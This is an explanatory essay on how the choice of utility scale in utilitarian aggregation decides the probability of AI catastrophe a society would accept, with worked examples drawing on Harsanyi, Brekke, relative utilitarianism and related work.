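# How the scaling of individual utilities decides how much AI catastrophe risk a society accepts

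## The problem of adding up people's acceptance of AI risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring very large benefits, such as cures for most diseases and far longer lives, but some of the people building it think it could also kill everyone. People differ in how much of that risk they would accept for the benefits. A society that wants to base its decision on its members' preferences has to combine these attitudes into a single decision. Utilitarianism, the moral view that the best option is the one with the greatest total of individual well-being, suggests adding up how much each person would gain or lose from going ahead. This requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Preferences do not come with such a scale, and the total can depend heavily on which one somebody picks.

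In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the danger of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's team for the science of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, so people are now publicly debating whether to pause or go ahead.

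### One choice, three outcomes

The simplest version of the decision has two options, pausing or going ahead. Under a pause, people work, age and die much as they do now, without the advanced AI. Going ahead ends in catastrophe with probability p, in which case everyone dies, and in success with probability 1 − p, in which case the AI delivers its benefits. Real decisions are more complicated, because a pause may be short or long, safety research may lower p while it lasts, and a disaster may leave survivors. But the three outcomes of pause, catastrophe and success are enough to show how one person's acceptance of risk combines with another's.

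*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) begins with almost the same choice, between launching superintelligent AI at once and never launching it. It assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without the AI and about 1,400 with it, if new medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching then lengthens expected life as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, or p is below about 97%. This limit depends on how much success would add. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be one third (1 − 40/60). If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be two thirds.

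Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner acting for humanity as a whole would accept in return for faster economic growth. They find that the planner may prefer not to develop AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero. This conclusion can reverse only if well-being can rise without limit as people grow richer.

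Bostrom's average treats a year of life as worth the same to everyone, and Growiec and Prettner's planner has a single set of preferences. Both calculations therefore leave out disagreement between people and fix in advance how one person compares with another. To see what goes into that comparison, it helps to start with what a single person's choices reveal.

### Measuring preference with gambles

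Bostrom likens the AI decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. She could die on the operating table, live on with the disease, or be cured. We may know that she ranks the cure first and death last, but this ranking doesn't show how good or bad she considers life with the disease. We can learn more from the risks she would take to be cured. She would accept the operation at a 1% risk of death and refuse it at 90%, and at some risk in between, say 30%, she would be indifferent.

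Now give death the number 0 and the cure the number 100. Living with the disease is, for her, exactly as good as a 70% chance of the cure with a 30% chance of death, so its number has to be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Economists call a scale built in this way a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s the two showed that such a scale exists for anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions:

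- She can put all gambles in one consistent order.
- For any middling outcome, some mixture of a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
- Her ranking of two gambles does not change when someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third.

A person who meets these conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

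The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary. Death could instead be −50 and the cure 150. The disease would then be 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × (−50) = 90, and every choice would stay the same. At a 20% risk of death, the operation has an expected utility of 80 against 70 for the disease on the first scale, and 110 against 90 on the second. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with a different zero and a different size of degree. In general, multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant gives numbers that represent the same preferences over gambles, as Karni and Weymark (2024) set out in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*.

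The ratio between two steps stays the same under every such change, though the size of each step can change. On the first scale, going from death to the disease is worth 70 points and going from the disease to the cure is worth 30. On the second scale, the same steps are worth 140 and 60. At a 20% risk, the operation is worth 10 points to her on the first scale and 20 on the second, and neither number can yet be compared with another patient's points.

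### The maximum acceptable risk

The AI decision has the same form. Catastrophe corresponds to death on the operating table, the pause to the disease, and success to the cure. A person's maximum acceptable risk, r, is the probability of catastrophe at which she is indifferent between going ahead and pausing. If catastrophe has utility 0 and success has utility 1, going ahead at risk r has an expected utility of r × 0 + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − r. Since she is indifferent, the pause also has utility 1 − r.

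Someone with an r of 2% therefore rates the pause at 0.98, almost level with success, while someone with an r of 95% rates it at 0.05, close to catastrophe. Each favours going ahead when p is below their own r and pausing when p is above it.

A person's r depends on the alternatives, so it varies from one choice to another. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A plane passenger would refuse because she loses little by staying on the ground. The heart patient accepts 30% because her life without the operation is bad and a cure would greatly improve it. Her r also depends on her attitude to risk itself, and we can't tell from r alone how much is due to that attitude and how much to her circumstances.

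Some people fall outside the model. A person who would not want the advanced AI even if it were perfectly safe ranks the pause above success and accepts no risk. Another may want success but refuse any chance of extinction, even one in a trillion. Her preferences violate the second condition above, because no mixture of success and catastrophe is exactly as good to her as the pause, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility cannot represent them. Everyone else has an r between 0 and 1.

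### What a utilitarian sum needs

Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the scale from 0 to 1 is one choice among many. On any other permitted scale, catastrophe has some utility a, and success lies some distance b above it:

| Outcome | Catastrophe at 0, success at 1 | Any other permitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | a |
| Pause | 1 − r | a + b(1 − r) |
| Success | 1 | a + b |

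Going ahead at probability p has an expected utility of a + b(1 − p). Subtracting the utility of the pause gives the person's net gain from going ahead, b(r − p). This gain depends on the distance b but not on the constant a, so a utilitarian does not need to know whose life is better in absolute terms, at least if the same people are alive at the start under both options.

The social sum is the total of b(r − p) over everybody, each with their own b and their own r. It favours going ahead as long as p is below a certain value, the social threshold p\*:

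p\* = (b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

The threshold is thus an average of everyone's maximum acceptable risk, weighted by b, the distance between catastrophe and success on each person's scale. A utilitarian needs these distances in comparable units, but people's choices between gambles on the three outcomes reveal only r. No matter how many such choices a person makes, they give no information about b.

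With two people, one at 2% and one at 95%, the sum can therefore give almost any answer in between without any change in either person's preferences. If their distances are equal, p\* is 48.5%. If the second person's distance is a hundred times the first's, p\* rises to about 94%, and if it is a hundredth, p\* falls to about 3%.

The best-known attempt to derive a utilitarian sum from individual preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that every individual's ranking of gambles meets the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that society's ranking meets them too, and that society prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. In the version that Karni and Weymark give, society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a positive weight for each person.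 The theorem does not determine the right weights, which also depend on the scale chosen for each individual's utility. Doubling one person's utility numbers and halving her weight leaves society's ranking unchanged.

In the three-outcome model, the weight and the unit have the same effect, so b can stand for their product. Harsanyi's conditions then require only that p\* lie between the lowest and highest r in the population. This requirement is hard to dispute, since everyone wants to go ahead when the risk is below the lowest r, and everyone wants the pause when it is above the highest. But people disagree about risks between the two, and the theorem allows p\* to fall anywhere in that range.

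### Two kinds of people with a very high r

The gap matters most for people whose r is close to 1, because a large b for them can raise the average a lot. Bostrom's discussion of how the best timing differs between people suggests who they are. The old and the sick have less time left to wait through a pause, so he argues that they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and secure. So should people for whom additional years lose little value as life gets longer, because they gain more from a success that brings centuries of life.

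Suppose, for simplicity, that two people each want as many expected years of life as possible. The first is dying and has one year left, but would have 20 if AI succeeds. His maximum acceptable risk is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. The second is healthy and has 40 years left, but expects 800 if AI succeeds. Her maximum acceptable risk is 1 − 40/800, which is also 95%.

These two would give the same answer about any gamble between catastrophe, the pause and success, because both value the step from the pause to success at 19 times the step from catastrophe to the pause. In years, however, he stands to lose one and gain 19, while she stands to lose 40 and gain 760. He accepts the risk because he has so little time left, and she accepts it, with an ordinary lifetime at stake, because she expects so much from success. r cannot justify giving special attention to his claim and not hers, or treating hers as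 greater because more years are at stake, though one could hold either view on other grounds.

The dying are a small but not negligible minority. Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is somewhat under one person in a hundred. Many of these people do not know that they are in their last year, and not all who know would want to risk everyone else's life. If the sum gives each person the same b, a group of this size moves p\* by less than one percentage point, even if every member has an r close to 1. The group can dominate the sum only if the scale gives its members a much larger b than other people.

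### A shared probability of catastrophe

The analysis so far assumes that everyone agrees on p, as does the rest of it, but in reality people's estimates differ widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The same paper found a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard and were surveyed before it began. Estimates from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, differ from those of experts in the field by roughly a factor of ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

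People can agree on how much risk is acceptable and still disagree about a pause. Two people with an r of 15% will take opposite sides if one believes that p is 5% and the other that it is 50%. Two people may also oppose going ahead for different reasons, one because she thinks the odds are bad and the other because he would not accept even good odds. A count of votes for and against a pause therefore mixes beliefs about p with willingness to take risks. Asking people for their r avoids this, because a person can name the probability at which she would be indifferent without estimating the actual probability. Harsanyi's theorem also has everyone rank the same gambles with the same probabilities.

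People who agree on p may still disagree, as Bostrom points out, about how good life after a success would be, and r reflects that disagreement. Someone who doubts that advanced AI would slow ageing expects a smaller benefit, and so has a lower r, than someone with the same values who is sure it would.

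## One set of preferences, three scales, three answers

One way to set each person's distance between catastrophe and success is to pick two outcomes and give each of them the same number for everybody. Health economists already do this when they compare treatments competing for public money. They put death at 0 and full health at 1 for every person they survey, and then average people's numbers for the other states of health, as Jakubczyk (2022) explains in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*

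The AI decision has three outcomes, so there are three pairs to choose from: catastrophe and success, catastrophe and pause, or pause and success. Each pair gives a different formula for the social threshold p\*. An imaginary society of a hundred people with fixed preferences shows how much the results can differ. Sixty of them accept a catastrophe risk of at most 1%, thirty accept at most 10%, and ten accept at most 97%. A simple majority would vote to go ahead only if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%.

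### Catastrophe at 0, success at 1

On this scale the pause has a utility of 1 − r, as before. Going ahead at probability p is worth 1 − p to every person, so it is worth n(1 − p) to n people together. The pause is worth the sum of their individual values of 1 − r. At the social threshold the two totals are equal:

n(1 − p\*) = (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂) + … + (1 − rₙ)

n − np\* = n − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

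p\* = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The threshold is the arithmetic mean of everyone's r. For the hundred people, it is (60 × 1% + 30 × 10% + 10 × 97%) / 100 = 13.3%.

Everyone has the same weight here, but the ten boldest people contribute 9.7 of the 13.3 percentage points. Without them, the threshold for the other ninety would be 4%. Still, one person in a hundred can move p\* by at most one point.

### Catastrophe at 0, pause at 1

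Now ordinary life under a pause has a utility of 1 for everybody. A person is indifferent between going ahead and the pause at her own r, so (1 − r) times her utility of success must equal 1. Her utility of success is therefore 1/(1 − r), which is about 1.01 for the sixty most cautious people, 1.11 for the thirty in the middle and 33.3 for the ten boldest.

The pause is worth n to n people together. Going ahead is worth 1 − p times the sum of their utilities for success. Setting the totals equal gives:

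(1 − p\*) × [1/(1 − r₁) + 1/(1 − r₂) + … + 1/(1 − rₙ)] = n

1 − p\* = n / [1/(1 − r₁) + 1/(1 − r₂) + … + 1/(1 − rₙ)]

p\* = 1 − n / [1/(1 − r₁) + 1/(1 − r₂) + … + 1/(1 − rₙ)]

The fraction in the last line is the harmonic mean of the values of 1 − r. A harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so small values pull it down strongly. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and 100 is just under 2, while their arithmetic mean is 50.5.

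For the hundred people, the sum in the brackets is 60/0.99 + 30/0.9 + 10/0.03, or about 60.6 + 33.3 + 333.3 = 427.3. The harmonic mean is 100/427.3, or 23.4%, and p\* is 76.6%.

The ten boldest people account for most of that sum. If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, the other ninety people lose a total of about 43 points from going ahead and the ten gain about 157, so going ahead raises the sum even though nine in ten people oppose it. Without the ten, the threshold would fall to 4.2%.

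### Pause at 0, success at 1

The last pair sets the pause at 0 and success at 1 for everyone, so only the utility of catastrophe, c, varies. If a person is indifferent between pausing and going ahead at a catastrophe risk of r, then r × c + (1 − r) × 1 = 0, so c = 1 − 1/r. This puts c at −99 for the sixty most cautious people, −9 for the thirty in the middle and −0.03 for the ten boldest.

Going ahead at probability p is worth p(1 − 1/r) + (1 − p) to each person, which simplifies to 1 − p/r. The pause is worth 0, so at the threshold the total for going ahead must also be 0:

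(1 − p\*/r₁) + (1 − p\*/r₂) + … + (1 − p\*/rₙ) = 0

n = p\* × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

p\* = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

This is the harmonic mean of the r's themselves. For the hundred people, the reciprocals sum to 60/0.01 + 30/0.1 + 10/0.97, or about 6,000 + 300 + 10.3 = 6,310.3, so p\* is 100/6,310.3, or 1.6%.

The sixty most cautious people now almost entirely determine the outcome. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, they lose 240 points between them, while the other forty, who all want to go ahead, gain fewer than 25. Removing the ten boldest people would only lower the threshold from 1.6% to 1.4%.

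The general formula for p\* weights each person's r by that person's distance between catastrophe and success. The table gives each group's share of the total weight on each of the three scales.

| Scale | 60 people with r = 1% | 30 people with r = 10% | 10 people with r = 97% | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe 0, success 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 13.3% |
| Catastrophe 0, pause 1 | 14% | 8% | 78% | 76.6% |
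| Pause 0, success 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Going ahead is better on all three scales when p is below 1.6%, and pausing is better on all three when p is above 76.6%. Between those values, the answer depends on the scale. The median and mean estimates of AI researchers in the 2023 survey, 5% and 16.2%, both fall in this range. At the median, pausing is better only on the pause–success scale. At the mean, it is also better on the catastrophe–success scale, which leaves the catastrophe–pause scale as the only one on which going ahead is better.

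The catastrophe–pause scale always gives the highest threshold and the pause–success scale the lowest, not just in this example, because the harmonic mean of positive numbers is never above their arithmetic mean. The three thresholds are equal only if everyone has the same r.

### Why the unit has so much influence

A person's r fixes the ratio between the step down from the pause to catastrophe and the step up from the pause to success. For a cautious person with an r of 1%, the step up is only 1/99 as large as the step down. For a bold person with an r of 97%, it is about 32 times as large. Setting the step down to 1 for everyone therefore makes the bold person's step up about 32, while setting the step up to 1 makes the cautious person's step down 99. Whichever interval we use as the common unit, people for whom it is relatively small get large numbers for the other intervals.

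The economist Kjell Arne Brekke found this effect in cost-benefit analysis, where economists add up what people would pay for public goods such as clean air. In *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis* (1997), he explained that if a person values the unit of measurement less, it takes more units to express her interest, so her interest counts for more in the total.

An earlier paper, Brekke's *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?* (1993), gives an example with two people, a materialist and an environmentalist. The materialist values a unit of money a hundred times as much as a unit of environmental quality, and the environmentalist has the opposite preference. A project would cost each of them one unit of money and improve the environment by one unit.

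In money, the project is worth +99 to the environmentalist and −0.99 to the materialist, an average of about +49. In units of environmental quality, it is worth +0.99 to the environmentalist and −99 to the materialist, an average of about −49. The project would pass with money as the unit even if only one person in a hundred were an environmentalist, and it would fail with environmental quality as the unit even if 99 in a hundred were.

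The AI decision has the same structure, with the step down in place of money and the step up in place of the environment. Written as odds, r/(1 − r), a person's r is the number of steps down that one step up is worth to her. That number is 1/99 for the most cautious people in the example and about 32 for the boldest. On the catastrophe–pause scale, the odds at the social threshold are the arithmetic mean of everyone's odds, about 3.3 to 1. On the pause–success scale, they are the harmonic mean, about 0.016 to 1. The first figure is roughly 200 times the second.

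Real surveys have produced gaps just as large as the one in this example, despite its extreme numbers. *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income* (Medin, Nyborg and Bateman, 1998) uses people's answers about what they would pay for environmental goods, taken from seven studies, to calculate the highest cost per person at which each project would still be worthwhile. That cost is the arithmetic mean of the answers if money is worth the same to everyone, and the harmonic mean if the environmental good is worth the same to everyone. Across 18 groups of respondents, the arithmetic mean was between about 2 and 307 times the harmonic mean, even with everyone who would pay nothing left out.

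The choice of unit did not always change the decision. One Norwegian project would have cost each household between $43 and $65 a year, which was below the highest acceptable cost with either unit. But this result held only when Medin and colleagues excluded people who would pay nothing. When they counted these people as willing to pay a very small amount, the highest acceptable cost with the environmental good as the unit fell to $1.30.

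### Dominance by the most cautious

The term "utility monster" comes from an objection Robert Nozick raised against utilitarianism, and it refers to someone whose gains are so large on the chosen scale that the sum favours them over everyone else. The ten boldest people come close to this on the catastrophe–pause scale, where success is worth 33 times as much as ordinary life to each of them.

On the pause–success scale, by contrast, a person's possible losses can be so large that the sum protects her almost regardless of what others could gain. This is easy to miss in the example because the most cautious people are also the majority. Suppose instead that sixty people in a hundred would accept a risk of up to 99%, thirty up to 90%, and ten only up to 3%. The catastrophe–success scale gives this society a threshold of 86.7%, while the pause–success scale gives 23.4%, even though ninety of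 the hundred would accept a risk of 90%.

A single person can shift the threshold greatly on two of the three scales. If someone with an r of one in a million joins the original hundred, her weight on the pause–success scale is a million, against about 6,300 for all the others together, and the threshold falls from 1.6% to about 0.01%. On the catastrophe–success scale, she lowers it only from 13.3% to 13.2%. The catastrophe–pause scale is just as sensitive to people with a very high r. One newcomer who would accept any risk up to 99.9999% raises its threshold from 76.6% to 99.99%.

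As one person's r approaches zero, p\* on the pause–success scale also approaches zero, no matter how many other people there are or what they want. Medin and colleagues ran into the same limit when an environmental good was the common unit. If one respondent would pay nothing for the good, no project with any cost per person is worthwhile. They point out that an answer of zero is hard to interpret, because it may come from someone who does not care about the good or from someone who cares a great deal and objects to putting a price on it.

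Answers about tiny risks of catastrophe would be at least as hard to interpret. A person who says "one in a million" may only mean that the risk should be very small, and might as easily have said "one in ten thousand". That answer would make her weight on the pause–success scale a hundred times smaller. If all sixty cautious people in the example said 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold on this scale would fall from 1.6% to 0.17%, while the thresholds on the other two scales would move by about half a percentage point or less. Small differences between answers near 100% have a similar effect on the catastrophe–pause scale. If the ten boldest people said 99% instead of 97%, its threshold would rise from 76.6% to 90.9%.

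Both scales are therefore a fragile basis for policy, because a few answers that people find hard to give precisely can determine the result. In one of the environmental surveys, which had about 1,800 usable answers, removing the smallest positive answer nearly halved the gap between the two means.

### Why none of the scales is neutral

The catastrophe–success scale may seem to avoid the problem, since it gives every person a weight of 1. But that weight is the distance between catastrophe and success, which is exactly what this scale makes equal by assumption. The other two scales make a different distance equal:

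| Distance | Catastrophe 0, success 1 | Catastrophe 0, pause 1 | Pause 0, success 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe to pause | 1 − r | 1 | (1 − r)/r |
| Pause to success | r | r/(1 − r) | 1 |
| Catastrophe to success | 1 | 1/(1 − r) | 1/r |

Each column has a 1 in a different row, and the other two distances in that column vary with r. No scale can make more than one distance the same for two people who differ in r, because r fixes the ratios between a person's three distances. Anyone who chooses one of these scales is therefore claiming that a particular pair of outcomes is equally far apart for everybody, and choices between gambles provide no evidence for that claim.

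The dying man and the healthy woman discussed earlier show how substantial this claim is. Both have an r of 95%, so each of the three scales gives them equal weight. On the catastrophe–pause scale, his one remaining year counts as much as her forty. On the pause–success scale, the 19 years he could gain count as much as the 760 she could gain.

Counting life years is also a choice of unit, and it also favors some people over others. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) argue in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that adding up benefits in any common unit treats one more unit as equally valuable no matter who receives it, and tends to be unfair to people who have little of it. Using money tends to disadvantage the poor, and using life years tends to disadvantage people with a short life expectancy.

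The catastrophe–success scale has an attractive property that the others lack, which is that opposite views balance out when averaged. Jakubczyk illustrates this with two friends, Rachel and Ross, who disagree about the worst possible state of health. Compared with full health, Rachel considers that state twice as bad as death, and Ross considers death twice as bad as that state. Since their views are exact opposites, one might expect the average to treat the two as equally bad, and it does if each person's largest possible loss counts as 1. On the usual scale, with death at 0 and full health at 1, the worst state is at −1 for Rachel and 0.5 for Ross, so the average of −0.25 makes it worse than death.

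In the AI decision, the largest possible loss is the fall from success to catastrophe, so Jakubczyk's method leads to the catastrophe–success scale. That scale treats bold and cautious people symmetrically. If everyone's r changes to 1 − r, as it did between the two societies of a hundred above, p\* goes from 13.3% to 86.7%, which is 100% minus 13.3%. On the catastrophe–pause scale, p\* goes from 76.6% to 98.4%, so the threshold is high even when everyone's attitude is reversed.

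This symmetry is a reason to prefer the catastrophe–success scale, but it does not show that the distance from catastrophe to success is the same for everyone. Jakubczyk regards the choice of which properties to require as normative. Karni and Weymark, who defend the same scale on other grounds, also call its comparisons between people a normative judgment.

*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) shows that the choice of fixed points also affects who has the stronger claim to extra income. If everyone's utility is set to 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the poverty line, a very risk-averse person just below the line can have a weaker claim than a less risk-averse person just above it. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this odd and propose a scale on which everyone has the same utility at the poverty line and gains the same utility from a little more income there. Anyone below the line then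 has a stronger claim than anyone above it. They chose this scale for its consequences and do not claim that it is unquestionably the best one.

The economist Per-Olov Johansson objected to Brekke's argument in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?* (1998), arguing that the right social weights cancel out any change of unit. Here too, if we multiply each person's numbers on the catastrophe–pause scale by her own 1 − r, we get the catastrophe–success scale back, and the threshold returns from 76.6% to 13.3%. But these are the right weights only if the distance between catastrophe and success is equal for everyone. If the distance between catastrophe and the pause is equal instead, the numbers need no correction and 76.6% is the right answer. Johansson acknowledges that finding the right weights is a formidable problem, because nobody can observe the social value of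 an extra unit of income or of an environmental good.

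## Relative utilitarianism and variance normalization

Johansson's correction only helps someone who already knows the right weights. Several economists have tried to derive these weights from general principles about how a group should combine its members' preferences, and arrived at a rule that works for any list of outcomes. The rule, called range normalization or the zero–one rule, rescales each person's utility so that their worst outcome on the list is 0 and their best is 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these rescaled utilities. If the list contains only catastrophe, the pause and success, range normalization gives the catastrophe–success scale, with its threshold of 13.3% for the hundred people.

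### Relaxing Arrow's independence condition

The derivations respond to an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a social ranking and meet a few modest conditions:

- Society can rank all options consistently.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- No single person's ranking always decides the matter.
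- Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y, whatever they think of other options.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all these conditions when there are three or more options. The last condition, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, conflicts with using r. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and sixty of the hundred people prefer the pause while forty prefer going ahead. Under Arrow's condition, society may use no other information about them to choose between the two. It can't consider whether the sixty would accept a risk of 4.9% or only one in a billion, because we learn this by asking them about other gambles.

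*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a quotation that makes the same point, that we can only know one person's preference is stronger than another's by looking at how both people compare the two options with further ones. Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting social preferences respond to the strength of individual preferences, and relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that meets all the conditions. Without this change, measuring preferences with gambles would not have been enough to escape Arrow's theorem. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) points out that Amartya Sen had shown the theorem still holds for people with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences.

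Some independence remains, and Dhillon (1995) states one version of it in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, in which the AI delivers only part of its benefits, and everyone considers it as good as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of catastrophe. This outcome is redundant because everyone treats it as a mixture of two others. If everyone later changed the 80% to 60%, society's ranking of the original three outcomes, and of gambles on them, would have to stay the same.

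Dhillon and Mertens also need a continuity condition, which roughly prevents small changes in people's preferences from causing sudden jumps in society's. Without it, as Börgers and Choo note, a person's weight could depend on how many others share her preferences. Each of the sixty cautious people might then count for less because there are sixty of them. Dhillon saw no clear ethical reason for continuity, so she replaced it with a condition about groups: if we divide society into two groups and each group as a whole prefers one gamble to another, society must prefer it too. A key step in her 1998 article is that this condition makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences.

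Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, showed that this step fails as Dhillon stated it, and she confirmed that they had read her theorem as she intended. They did not know whether anyone could repair the proof, and in 2024 Karni and Weymark still described the question as open. The 1999 theorem does not use the condition about groups, so the counterexample does not affect it.

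### A planner's rate of exchange

Börgers and Choo give a simpler route to the same rule. They imagine watching a social planner choose between gambles that affect other people, and ask at what rate the planner trades one person's prospects for another's. For two people, Anna and Ben, this rate is the number of percentage points of probability the planner would be willing to move from Ben's best outcome to his worst in return for moving one point from Anna's worst outcome to her best.

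Three axioms together force the answer to be one point, for any two people:

- **Separability.** The rate between Anna and Ben depends only on their own preferences, so the planner may not give the ten boldest people extra weight for being a small minority.
- **Invariance.** The rate does not change when people change their minds about a redundant outcome. Given separability and a wide enough variety of possible preferences, the planner then cannot give someone less weight for having reckless or tasteless preferences.
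- **Anonymity.** The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Börgers and Choo say that they are describing a planner, not recommending one, and for their purposes it doesn't matter whether the axioms are morally attractive. Someone who wants to protect a small minority or discount reckless preferences can reject the axiom that prevents this, and then has no further reason to accept equal weights.

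### Conflicts between two people

Karni and Weymark argue on openly moral grounds. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another as a difference in probability, which is the gap between the two options on her utility scale from 0 to 1.

At a 5% probability of catastrophe, going ahead gives everyone a 95% chance of success. A person with an r of 1% values the pause as much as a 99% chance of success, so she prefers the pause by 4 percentage points. A person with an r of 97% values the pause only as much as a 3% chance, so he prefers going ahead by 92 points. On this measure, his preference is as strong as those of 23 people with an r of 1% combined.

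Their impartiality axiom concerns cases in which Anna prefers one gamble, Ben prefers another, and everyone else is indifferent between the two. If Anna's preference is exactly as strong as Ben's, society must be indifferent too. This implies equal weights, because by Harsanyi's theorem society ranks gambles by a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose Anna and Ben each prefer their gamble by 10 points, or 0.1 in utility. Choosing Anna's gamble over Ben's then changes the sum by 0.1 times her weight minus 0.1 times his. Since society is indifferent, this change must be zero, so the weights are equal. The same argument works for any other pair.

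The proof is short because its conclusion follows largely from how strength is measured. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that other measures would fit the same preferences, and that their arguments for using probabilities are contentious. One of these arguments is that two equal and opposite claims should stay equal if we dilute both in the same way, for example by replacing Anna's gamble with an even chance of either gamble. They also accept that they treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ. In this they follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who regarded equal capacity as an ethical principle that science could not demonstrate.

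Newer work adds to the case for relative utilitarianism but doesn't settle which unit is right. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from standard bargaining axioms and two more about randomization. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define utilities as comparable if a single unit can measure all of them. Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and a rule that multiplies people's gains all pass this test, each with a different unit. They conclude that choosing between these units requires further economic or normative grounds.

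The theorems are also hard to apply to the AI decision in practice. Both Karni and Weymark's proof and Börgers and Choo's require that, for each person, there are two gambles between which only that person has a preference. Catastrophe, the pause and success affect everybody, so gambles over these three outcomes alone don't meet this requirement. Börgers and Choo explain that it can hold only if there are more outcomes than people, and their own theorem needs more than six times as many outcomes as people. For the hundred people, that is over 600 outcomes. They do not find this unreasonable, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. But on such a long list, catastrophe and success may no longer be everyone's worst and best outcomes.

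### How a fear can lower a person's weight

Suppose the list includes a world in which everyone lives on in torment for centuries. Neither pausing nor going ahead can lead to it, but the sixty cautious people dread it. They would choose certain extinction over any gamble between torment and success with more than a 10% chance of torment. Torment is therefore at 0 on their scale, extinction at 0.9 and success at 1. The pause moves from 0.99 to 0.999. The other forty people consider torment exactly as bad as extinction, so their utilities do not change.

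A cautious person's distance between catastrophe and success is now 0.1, a tenth of what it was. The general formula for the threshold gives:

p\* = (60 × 0.1 × 1% + 30 × 1 × 10% + 10 × 1 × 97%) / (60 × 0.1 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 1) = 27.7%

The threshold has more than doubled from 13.3%, although nobody's preferences among the possible outcomes have changed. Each of the sixty still accepts a catastrophe risk of at most 1%. But the gap between torment and extinction, which has no bearing on the decision, now takes up most of their utility scale, so their share of the total weight falls from 60% to 13%. If they dreaded torment even more, the threshold would approach 31.8%, its value without the sixty.

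Hopes can also reduce a person's weight. If the ten boldest people imagined an unattainable paradise twice as far above catastrophe as success is, each would lose half their weight, and the original threshold of 13.3% would fall to 8.9%. Range normalization prevents anyone from becoming a utility monster by having intense preferences, but it gives less weight to people who can imagine something far better or far worse than the outcomes at stake.

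### Which outcomes belong on the list

One reply is to scale utilities using only the outcomes that society can bring about. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove a theorem for this approach, which assigns 0 to each person's worst feasible outcome and 1 to their best. This scaling excludes torment, so the threshold returns to 13.3%.

This approach has a problem when the set of feasible outcomes changes. Karni and Weymark concede that adding a new outcome may reverse society's ranking of two old ones, and they call this arguably unsatisfactory. In the AI decision, discovering a new danger can perversely make society more willing to go ahead. Suppose researchers discover that going ahead has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to torment. Torment then counts as a feasible outcome, and the threshold rises from 13.3% to about 27.7%.

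It is also unclear which outcomes count as options. Society cannot guarantee success, so it can only choose between the pause and going ahead at some probability of catastrophe. If these are the only options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the sum is a simple majority vote, with a threshold of 1%. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that rescaling separately for each decision can also make society's choices cyclical, so that it chooses B over A, C over B, and then A over C.

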